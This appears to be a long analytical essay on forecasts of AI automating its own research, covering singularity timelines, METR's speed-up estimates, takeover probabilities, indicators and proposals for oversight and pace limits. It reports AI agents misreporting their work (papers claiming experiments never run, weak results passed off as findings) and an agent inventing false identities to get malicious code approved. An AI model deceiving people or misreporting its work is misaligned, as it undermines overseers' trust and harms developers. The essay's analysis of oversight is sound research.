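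The forecasters also use this kind of calculation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast full automation of coding by extrapolating how much AI adds to normal speed, because people disagreed strongly about how METR's time horizons would grow. They know the data are thin. When a reader of the February review complained that one set of self-reported speed-ups ranged from 30 to 700 percent, the AI Futures Project replied that it really wished it had better estimates.

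Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the productivity gains assumed in the forecasts are implausibly high. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, before giving up its best AI models. The 98 percent figure assumes that research effort grows only with about the square root of the number of researchers, so a fiftieth of the staff working seven times as fast would get as much done as before.

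When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2 was worth 40 percent of the team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. In the same model, this implies that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast. That figure somewhat understates AI's effect because it leaves out the help GPT-5.2 was already giving, but that help would have to be very large to raise the speedup from 1.3 to the forecasts' seven.

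Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would leave a factor of about 1.6 in METR's doubling unexplained. AI could still have caused much of the acceleration, but a forecast that starts from 1.7 would start too high.

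His most important objection is that a SAR might not lead to TED-AI. Even perfect automation of AI research, which is what METR studied, might not produce AI that excels at medicine, law or running a company, because such AI might need data from those fields that nobody has collected. Kokotajlo expects faster research to overcome this problem by producing AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience. Neither side can settle this from METR's data, so the evidence for a SAR soon is better than the evidence for a sudden break soon afterwards.

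Davidson similarly calls METR's assessment a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under one-half and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He says recursive self-improvement will not begin at one fixed moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point after which it has clearly begun.

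### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

Apart from the risks of takeover, these predictions assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI down.

| Deadline | What should have happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2027 | A leading company would do better with only its AI researchers than with the best human team without AI (SAR) | Even odds in the filtered AI Futures Model |
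| Mid-November 2027 | AI is much better than people at almost everything | Christiano: about one in three. Cotra's naive extrapolation: yes |
| Mid-November 2027 | AI has taken over from humanity | Christiano: about 10% |
| End of 2027 | SAR | AI Futures Project: likely. Mowshowitz: a little under 50% |
| End of 2027 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project: 35–65% |
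| End of 2028 | Something close to a SAR | Mowshowitz: surprising if not |
| November 2029 | AI has taken over, if companies took no proactive steps | Christiano: about 50% |
| 2030 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | Patel: expected |
| One year after a software explosion begins | Better software alone has brought more than three years of progress | Davidson and Houlden: about 60%, and about 20% for more than ten years |

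A single miss would not refute a forecast of 10 or 35 percent. The forecasts of a SAR are easier to test, because all six of the AI Futures Project's methods predict one by mid-2028. If progress continues without a deliberate slowdown and no company is close to a SAR by the end of 2028, all six forecasts will have been too early. Outsiders may need help to find out, since the company that builds a SAR could be the only one able to run the comparison.

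## Why do others expect an extended period, and what do they predict?

A company could build a SAR without outsiders noticing, and many people doubt that even its own staff could name the day it happened. These doubters expect a singularity period, by which they mean at least three different things. Several heads of AI companies say the singularity has already begun and feels gradual to people living through it. Other writers think the automation of AI research is momentous but will never have a recognizable date. A group of computer scientists expects AI to keep improving quickly but thinks people and organizations will decide how fast it changes society.

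The same events could prove some of these predictions right and others wrong. Suppose that in 2028 AI takes over the last of a company's research and then improves more in three months than in the previous three years. That change would have a recognizable date, but it would not contradict the claim that the singularity began in 2025, and hospitals and courts might still need another decade to change.

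### Has it already begun?

In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the takeoff had started and that people would soon treat each new wonder as routine. On a podcast in July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports this alongside similar remarks by his rivals. Elon Musk has said the same since January, and DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, says humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity".

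Steady exponential growth can explain why change feels gradual. If AI becomes four times as good every year, then on any date the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Kurzweil said much the same about his own trend. But change would also feel gradual until shortly before a sudden takeoff, so the feeling is weak evidence about what comes next.

Whether the claim is true depends mostly on how the singularity is defined. Axios defines it as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and METR's findings suggest that this has happened at Anthropic. Vinge's singularity, in which people have to discard their old models of the world, has not happened. Even at Anthropic, people still run the research.

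AI leaders who say that the singularity has begun are also predicting several more years of acceleration, and they have a commercial interest in being believed. In the imaginary history at the start, 2026 looks like an early part of the singularity only because progress kept accelerating until 2031. If the pace had leveled off in 2027, historians would remember only a couple of years of rapid progress in software.

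### Automation without a date

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in "one recognizably discrete event". In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he calls this automation probably the most important thing that will happen in the field over the coming year, and he expects most of it to take place out of public view.

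Ball imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for small efficiency gains and 200 investigate entirely new approaches. AI will soon be able to do much of the coding and testing for both groups. It is much worse at coming up with an interesting research agenda, and in an even worse position to win internal arguments over scarce chips, so the company would hand these kinds of work over to AI at different times. Anthropic says its own staff went through similar stages, writing all the code themselves until 2023, then copying snippets from chatbots, and letting agents write whole files from 2025.

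Ball also considers how much faster progress might get. He starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human researchers make a company's AI software about four times as efficient each year. The table converts Ball's scenarios into doublings to show the change in pace more clearly.

| Scenario | Efficiency gain per year | Doublings per year | Pace, compared with human researchers alone |
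|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | 4-fold | 2 | 1 |
| AI adds a fifth to the annual gain | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| AI doubles the annual gain | 8-fold | 3 | 1.5 |
| AI multiplies the annual gain by ten | 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Ball thought the bottom row was unlikely. But Cotra reads the METR assessment as showing that software at Anthropic is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, about the pace in that row. If she is right, progress sped up more within eight months than Ball expected, without the kind of event he doubted would occur.

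Ball had also predicted that outsiders might miss it. He compared them to someone standing beside a road, who can't easily tell a car doing 200 miles per hour from one doing 300, and he expected pundits to conclude that automated research had been hype. He did not rule out a stranger outcome in which AI finds new approaches, which he compared to the car learning to fly, and which bystanders would notice. He returned to the subject in a November post, discussed by Mowshowitz, about what to call recursive self-improvement and how to approach it.

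In *Import AI 455*, the May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated when a leading AI model would first train its own successor without human help. He did not expect this in 2026, and put the chance at 30 percent by the end of 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028. These figures imply a chance of about 43 percent for 2028 if it has not happened by the end of 2027. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

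Clark thinks that AI can get this far without being very creative. Every so often someone has an idea that transforms the field, but most of the work is making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI has become good at many parts of this. On a hard test of reproducing the results of published research, the best agent's score rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent 15 months later. In another test, where agents adapt small models to particular tasks, they scored 25 to 28 percent in the spring of 2026, compared with 51 percent for models adapted by human experts.

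Clark expected AI to build a smaller model before it could build a leading one. OpenAI partly met that expectation in July, when it announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. An AI that can only do engineering would improve itself more slowly than one that also has new ideas, so Clark's argument fits an extended period better than a single event. Still, he writes of crossing a "Rubicon", and if a model trained its own successor, historians could debate whether that date marked the singularity.

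### Organizations that change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that in fields where mistakes endanger people, adoption trails invention by decades.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the transformation of society more than AI's abilities will. They have founded a research organization, STABL, partly to measure how close AI is to automating its own research.

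They use medicine as an example. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test on patients. If AI cuts discovery to a month, patients get the drug after about six years instead of ten. A far better AI could save at most another month. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often stop the analysis there instead of asking how to make testing faster. If regulators found a safe way to halve the trials, the drug would arrive in just over three years.

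Cost can also slow adoption. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one person would spend almost $6 million over 250 working days, which few employers could afford until prices fall a long way.

This kind of period is compatible with a sudden break inside an AI company. The 2.1 percent growth in American output per hour fits such a period well, but it would also fit a world a few months before a break. Clark agrees that slow parts of the economy, such as drug trials, will hold back the fast ones.

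But Clark also describes a way around slow organizations. He expects new companies that own or rent a lot of computing power and employ few people. These could form a "machine economy" inside the human one and increasingly trade with one another. Such a company would have few staff to retrain and no old procedures to redesign, though it would still need permits, customers and clinical trials. How long the effects take therefore depends partly on whether existing organizations have to adopt AI or new companies can use it to compete with them.

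### Why practice may be the bottleneck

Clark's milestone concerns AI research alone, but many people who expect a sudden break assume that an AI able to do this research would soon become superhuman at everything else. Tom Reed (2026) questions this assumption in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. He expects that AI systems improving themselves inside a data center would seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at tests.

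In Reed's view, AI becomes good at what it can practice, and AI companies often have to supply that practice one piece at a time. At Mechanize, which builds training exercises for AI, an engineer spends about a week on an exercise that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Coding is the easy case because the internet contains huge numbers of finished programs, while for most other work it contains descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

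People usually reply that better algorithms will learn from less data, but Reed argues that this doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that AI systems could make up for missing data with simulations, because they couldn't check whether success in a simulation meant success outside it. Automatic grading can mislead even in coding. On SWE-bench, a widely used test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the submissions that automated graders accept. Some facts, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until the customers choose.

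If this is right, progress in each field depends on how quickly actions there produce results. A coding agent that gets a test result every minute can go through more than 500,000 rounds of trial and error in a year, while an agent that opens restaurants and waits six months for results can go through only two. Opening 1,000 restaurants at once would teach it far more per round, but it would still have only two chances a year to act on the lessons. This delay has the same effect as Ord's generation time, but it occurs outside the laboratory.

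Reed's argument applies mainly to the step from a SAR to an AI that beats experts in every field, a step Tadepalli also doubted. It is weak against the automation of AI research itself, because AI companies can practice that on their own projects. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. The most serious challenge to it is an AI that learns a new job as it goes, like a capable new employee. He doubts that researchers could perfect such a system without a wide range of real problems to try it on. But AI companies already have customers in many industries who could supply some of those problems.

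### Tests of open-ended research

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their explanation, which differs somewhat from Reed's, is that a company can train a model on millions of attempts at a task when a computer can score each one, but nobody can score that many research agendas.

Their main evidence is the experiment with unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio cited. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on each of two research questions. For each question, it could spend $3,000 on the model and had additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

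The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, the agents only added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

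Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The choice of model and software probably didn't cause the failures, since Kirgis and colleagues saw almost all the same ones when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

Two later tests also went badly for AI. For one of them, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up papers and listed what each paper would have to achieve. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. A scientist can learn from a weak but honest paper,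 but checking these 114 would have taken more time than they saved.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains. This is a hard standard, because most human ideas fail and the test compares AI with one that worked.

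But checkability can't be the whole explanation. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They fail 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models, even though a computer can test such code. In *Import AI 483*, Clark (2026) describes 60 simulated robot tasks, which a simulator can also check. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded about 22 percent of the time. Reed's explanation fits the robot results better, since language models have had little practice at moving things.

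### What happened in mathematics

Clark put the chance for 2027 at only 30 percent because AI had not yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way". The examples from mathematics that he gave in May were modest. In one, a team used an AI system on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system produced 13 solutions, and the team thought one of them was interesting.

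Six months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists it with other results from the same week in November. Anthropic and OpenAI posted, five hours apart, rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation. By Clark's reasoning, his figure for 2027 should now be higher.

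These results are the best evidence that the gap may close. A computer can check a finished proof but can't easily score a half-finished one, so whoever is searching has to judge which approaches to abandon. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at this. But a person also worked on the Riemann proof and may have supplied some of the judgment. A search for a proof also has a clear end, whereas the agents in the experiment had to decide when they had answered the question well enough.

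Bauschard also lists work that is harder to check. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, which took 22 minutes. A Stanford physicist posted a proposal about quantum gravity after months of work with the same model. The sketchbook is a difficult case for Reed, because it seems unlikely that anyone had trained the model to do this. Still, people publicize their successes more than their failures, and physicists may need years to judge the proposal.

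The negative test results are also going out of date quickly. By November, newer models had replaced both models in the Kirgis experiment, and the team planned to repeat it. Clark has seen scores on many tests rise from poor to nearly perfect within a year or so. Most of those tests had checkable answers, so they are a doubtful guide to progress on tests that don't. But Anthropic's progress apparently doubled while people still supplied most of the judgment, so AI's shortfall in judgment hasn't prevented a large acceleration. That shortfall is a reason to expect the last stage of automation to take longer, but it is weak evidence that this stage won't happen by 2030.

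### Is a two-year period long enough to matter?

People who fear a sudden break can accept that it has no exact date and still argue that this matters little. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. A two-year singularity would be over before a law like that could pass. Mowshowitz, who also sees no single starting moment, argues that a plan is "not a good plan" if it needs more time than 2027 may allow. He says the same of plans that have no fallback if events take longer.

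Altman's account is somewhat reassuring because people get used to new technology quickly, but they can do so without having had any say in it. Axios reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works on technology and society at Google, warned that AI is advancing faster than governments, markets and courts were designed to handle.

Ball's answer is better because it doesn't depend on how long the period lasts. He thinks automated research justifies targeted policy whether it is a modest acceleration or something new, and he wants a measure that would let outsiders see more of it as it unfolds. If automation proceeds task by task, there will be progress to report before it is complete. Even two years would be enough for some precautions, such as the security work that Christiano thinks could take AI companies up to a year.

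Clark largely shares the worry and isn't sure that society is ready. He points out that small errors could build up when AI systems train their successors. If a method for keeping AI in line with human intentions were 99.9 percent accurate in each generation, its accuracy would fall to about 95 percent after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. Fifty generations would take more than 12 years if a new one came every three months, but less than a year if one came every week. A longer period helps only if people use the extra time to check and correct each generation.

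Kapoor and colleagues can reply that the effects on society will take much longer than two years, whatever happens in the laboratories. They want to use that time to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks. Their reply is persuasive for changes that require wide adoption, such as job losses in hospitals, but much less so for harms that don't require any. In a security test that the UK's AI Security Institute described in August, an Anthropic agent invented false identities and tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. The agent did no known damage, but no organization had to adopt it before it could try.

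Reed would dispute the two years. If AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, superintelligence will follow thousands of visible deployments, so outsiders will have warning. Hospitals, armies and manufacturers would also have bargaining power, because AI companies would need their data.

### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

People who expect an extended period have made fewer dated predictions than those who expect a single event. The table covers Altman's 2025 essay, Ball's February essay, Clark's May essay, and the writings by Kapoor and his coauthors mentioned above.

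| Subject | Altman | Ball and Clark | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capabilities | Robots that can do real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | AI trains its own successor: 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark). AI "workforces" in the hundreds of thousands at each leading company by about early 2028 (Ball) | Continued fast improvement, with no date |
| Adoption | No dated forecast | Fast in coding and slower where work meets the physical world (Clark), with no date | Slower than capabilities, and by decades in safety-critical fields |
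| Output | One person can do much more in 2030 than in 2020, with no growth figure | Large productivity gains wherever AI is used (Clark), with no growth figure | Large potential benefits, with no growth figure |
| Jobs | Whole classes of jobs disappear, with no date | A growing share of companies with few employees (Clark), with no figure | A subject they plan to study |
| Number of leading companies | None | None | Highly capable models remain widely available, with no number |

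Altman's prediction about robots and Clark's about a self-training model are the easiest to check. Robots succeed 22 percent of the time in simulation, which suggests they have a long way to go by the end of 2027, though scores on other tests have risen from similar levels to near-perfect in about that much time.

The widest disagreement is about how soon AI can automate research. Kapoor said in August that full automation of open-ended research was still a long way off, according to a Nature Portfolio article published in Chinese. Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI will be training its own successors by the end of 2028. Both could be right if building a successor takes mostly engineering rather than open-ended research, as Clark believes.

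None of them says how many companies will be in the lead by 2030, although this was one of the sharpest disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If capable models stay widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, no company can be very far ahead. Reed describes a different possibility, in which AI companies can't get the data they need from customers, so they take over one industry after another to collect it themselves. There might then be only a few leading companies, all very large, even if progress was never close to sudden.

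## Which observations would tell a break from a fast stretch?

One way to tell a break from a stretch of fast progress is to count how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. Suppose the speed record for a vehicle has risen by 2 kilometers per hour every year and now stands at 100, so the trend predicts 102 for next year. If a new design reaches 142 that year, it beats the trend by 40, or 20 years of progress at the old rate. If the record instead starts to rise by 4 kilometers per hour every year, progress is twice as fast, but no single year contains a large jump.

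AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used this measure in a 2020 survey of past technologies. It examined several dozen trends in areas such as ships, bridges, explosives and superconductors, and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once. One was the first nuclear weapons, which released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. But the group found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

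Jumps of this size were rare, averaging about one per trend every thousand years. The true rate is probably lower because the group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

### Two years of progress in one year

By this measure, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before describes an acceleration rather than a jump. Bot Mutiny puts this as about two years of progress at the earlier pace in the last year. On the company's index, the pace rose from about 15 points a year to 29. If Anthropic's staff get a better model every two months, each one now adds 4.8 points instead of 2.5. The extra 2.3 points equal less than two months of progress at the old rate. Over a full year, the extra progress would total about 11 months at the old rate, spread across six models.

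The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's gain on Epoch's index into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87, in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The equivalent in months of earlier progress depends on which trend one extends. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three since 2024.

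| Earlier doubling time | What 2.86 doublings would have taken | Jump beyond the two months that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 7 months | 20 months | 18 months |

Either way, the jump is far smaller than the ones AI Impacts counted. But the survey's standard of a century of progress is too strict for a field that changes this fast. A five-year jump would fall far short of it, even though the last five years of AI progress include ChatGPT and everything released since.

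It also takes time to tell a jump from a steeper trend. In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to say, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have produced it with an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't sustain. Months later, in the fall, METR's data on unreleased models showed that a jump alone was a poor explanation.

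A more basic limitation is that a singularity event need not involve a jump. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company with AI able to replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Each of those systems might be only slightly better than the last.

### Christiano's output test

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

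| Growth in five successive years | Growth over the first four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 100% | 2.6-fold | Slow takeoff |
| 3%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 100% | 1.2-fold | Fast takeoff |

The test uses output, which statisticians already measure, and no AI company can redact the result. It also doesn't depend on what counts as intelligence. But it wouldn't detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress at one company, and it is unlikely to give a result soon. If output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37 percent in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. A result of "fast" would require output to double in one year.

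The test can also miss a break inside an AI company. Suppose a company's systems go from expert level to superintelligence in three weeks in 2028, but building factories, getting permits and finding customers then take years. World output might grow by 10 percent the next year, then by 20, 30, 50 and 100 percent in the years after that. Christiano's test would class this as a slow takeoff, which describes the economy fairly but leaves out the three-week jump inside the company.

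### Can anyone date the crossing?

Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold for faster AI progress. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

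In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that the company had already crossed it. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The possible dates for the crossing therefore range from July or earlier to some time after the filing.

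Anthropic's view in August was unclear. In its public report, the company put the speed-up at less than two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Small choices can move the date. If the index now rises by 29 points a year and the fastest earlier pace was 15, progress is 1.93 times as fast and Anthropic has not reached the threshold. If the earlier pace was 14, the ratio is 2.07 and it has. Nobody can measure the earlier pace that precisely. The rule requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible reason, so AI need not account for the whole doubling. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up would seem to satisfy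 the requirement about AI's role.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company has also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. METR had objected in its review of the February report that Anthropic overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a no.

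A rule that waits for an event would work well if there were a real break. If progress went from twice to twenty times the old pace within a month, it wouldn't matter whether the baseline was 14 points or 15. The rule works much worse for a gradual rise. Suppose the pace grows by 10 percent a month, and the true figure may be as much as 30 percent above or below any estimate. A doubling becomes possible once the estimate reaches about 1.5 times the old pace, but certain only once it reaches about 2.9 times, six and a half months later.

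That delay is tolerable for someone who expects a singularity lasting ten years. But Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, in which case the company would spend more than half of the remaining time arguing about whether it had passed the threshold. It would be safer to tighten precautions gradually as the estimate rises, or to act when the upper end of the range reaches two. The disagreement over the date is also weak evidence that progress up to November had been gradual, although Anthropic's redactions made the disagreement harder to settle.

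### What to watch until 2028

The table compares five indicators. Few forecasters have put numbers on them, so the figures in the last two columns are illustrative. They apply only if nobody deliberately slows progress.

| Indicator | Position in 2026 | By the end of 2028, if there is a break | By the end of 2028, if there is an extended period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Three months or more for the longest training runs | Weeks, and still falling | Shorter than now, but no longer falling much |
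| Slope of capability indices | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Ten or more times the earlier pace | Two to four times the earlier pace |
| Gap between internal and public models | Anthropic had an apparently stronger model it did not plan to release | Worth several years of earlier progress | Worth about a year or less |
| Gap between leading companies | No agreed measure | The leader pulls away | Rivals catch up within months |
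| Growth of world output | About 3% a year | Possibly unchanged until after the break | A little higher, or unchanged |

Generation time, the length of each pass, is probably the most informative indicator. If passes stopped getting shorter, Ord's theorem implies that this would be evidence against the most extreme version of a break, but not against a very large improvement in a single pass.

Release dates are a poor measure of how quickly the loop is completed, because a company can shorten the gap between releases by publishing more of its intermediate models or by training several at the same time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and Mythos came two months later, but those dates alone aren't enough to conclude that the loop sped up.

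The slope of an index is easier to observe, but it may change late. Chan and colleagues calculated how progress might speed up once AI did all the research. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, they found that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

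But after the first eight months, the pace would have risen only about 1.7-fold. That is well within the spread of METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's index, so an explosion like this could run for most of a year before anyone could confirm it from an index. A slope could also flatten because models had become too capable for the tests to measure, a problem that Kinniment and colleagues already face.

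The gap between internal and public models matters because the loop runs on the internal ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it did not plan to release a system it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies also run their models with far more computing power than the public can, roughly 10,000 times as much by his estimate. Outsiders can therefore underestimate what a company can do even with a publicly available model.

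The public can fall further behind an AI company's staff even if the delay in releasing models stays constant. If the public gets each model three months after the staff do, that delay equals six months of progress at the original pace once the pace has doubled, and two and a half years once it has risen tenfold. The same applies to a rival company. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a competitor a few months behind, which would make it more likely that one company wins outright. But if rivals can copy the leader's methods or get similar gains from their own AI, the gap could stay small even during a very fast takeoff. A small gap is therefore better evidence against Yudkowsky's single runaway project than against a singularity event.

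Output growth is likely to be the least useful of the five observations before 2029, because people who expect a break within a company and people who expect slow adoption can both predict ordinary growth until then.

### Would more data settle it?

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. Participants with strong views fell mostly into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward very high levels of automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

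Anthropic has since published data that very different curves fit equally well. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent around November 2027. An S-shaped curve through them, which starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again, passes 90 percent around January 2027. Someone who thinks the remaining work is much harder could draw a curve through the same points that levels off at 50 percent.

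Later figures will rule out some of these curves. If the share is still below 50 percent at the end of 2027, the first two were wrong. If it has reached 95 percent, the groups could still disagree about whether the last 5 percent is a detail that the company will soon automate or all the decisions that matter. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but an announcement that it had done so would probably start the same argument.

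If AI took over the last tasks, progress would either shoot up or not, and the two groups would have to agree. By then it might be too late for the answer to help. Toner and colleagues worry about a large acceleration that happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside the company. They conclude that better indicators are worth having even though it may be impossible to tell from the evidence in advance whether an explosion is coming. That seems right, because a government doesn't need to know which curve is correct to notice that a company is progressing much faster than expected.

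### Making the loop visible

Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Their paper, whose authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, proposes standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover bottlenecks, the returns to research, the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, and how companies oversee the AI systems involved.

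Better estimates of the returns to research would be especially valuable. To calculate them, researchers need to know how much each company spends on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. The paper also suggests that outside auditors could work inside AI companies permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The paper acknowledges in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely "is tricky and remains an area for future work", so companies could report warning signs of one before anyone has agreed on a definition.

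Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes a shorter list: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a first set of figures and said it planned to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company. Researchers could use the third measure to help estimate returns, but an outsider would also need to know how fast the software improved.

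Ord's work gives a strong reason to add generation time to these lists. A company could report when work on a model started, when training ended, and when the model began to help with research. Competitors might learn something from those dates, but much less than they would from training methods. The company would have to report a separate time for each kind of loop, because one average would hide the step that limits the overall speed.

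### Limiting the pace

Some proposals would limit progress as well as measure it. Clark describes a statement from about 1,337 employees of AI companies who want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at set capability levels as possible restrictions. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting the gain within a given period, but they warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favored.

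A monthly limit would have to allow for progress that comes in steps. Suppose a company may gain no more than 2.5 index points a month, and every three months it releases a model to its staff that is 7.25 points better than the last. Its average gain of about 2.4 points a month is within the limit, but it gains nothing in two of every three months and almost three times the limit in the third. The limit therefore needs to apply over a period longer than the generation time, which is another reason to find out how long that is.

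OpenAI's proposal uses measurements other than test scores. In November 2026, Pachocki published the company's figures for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the *loss*. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

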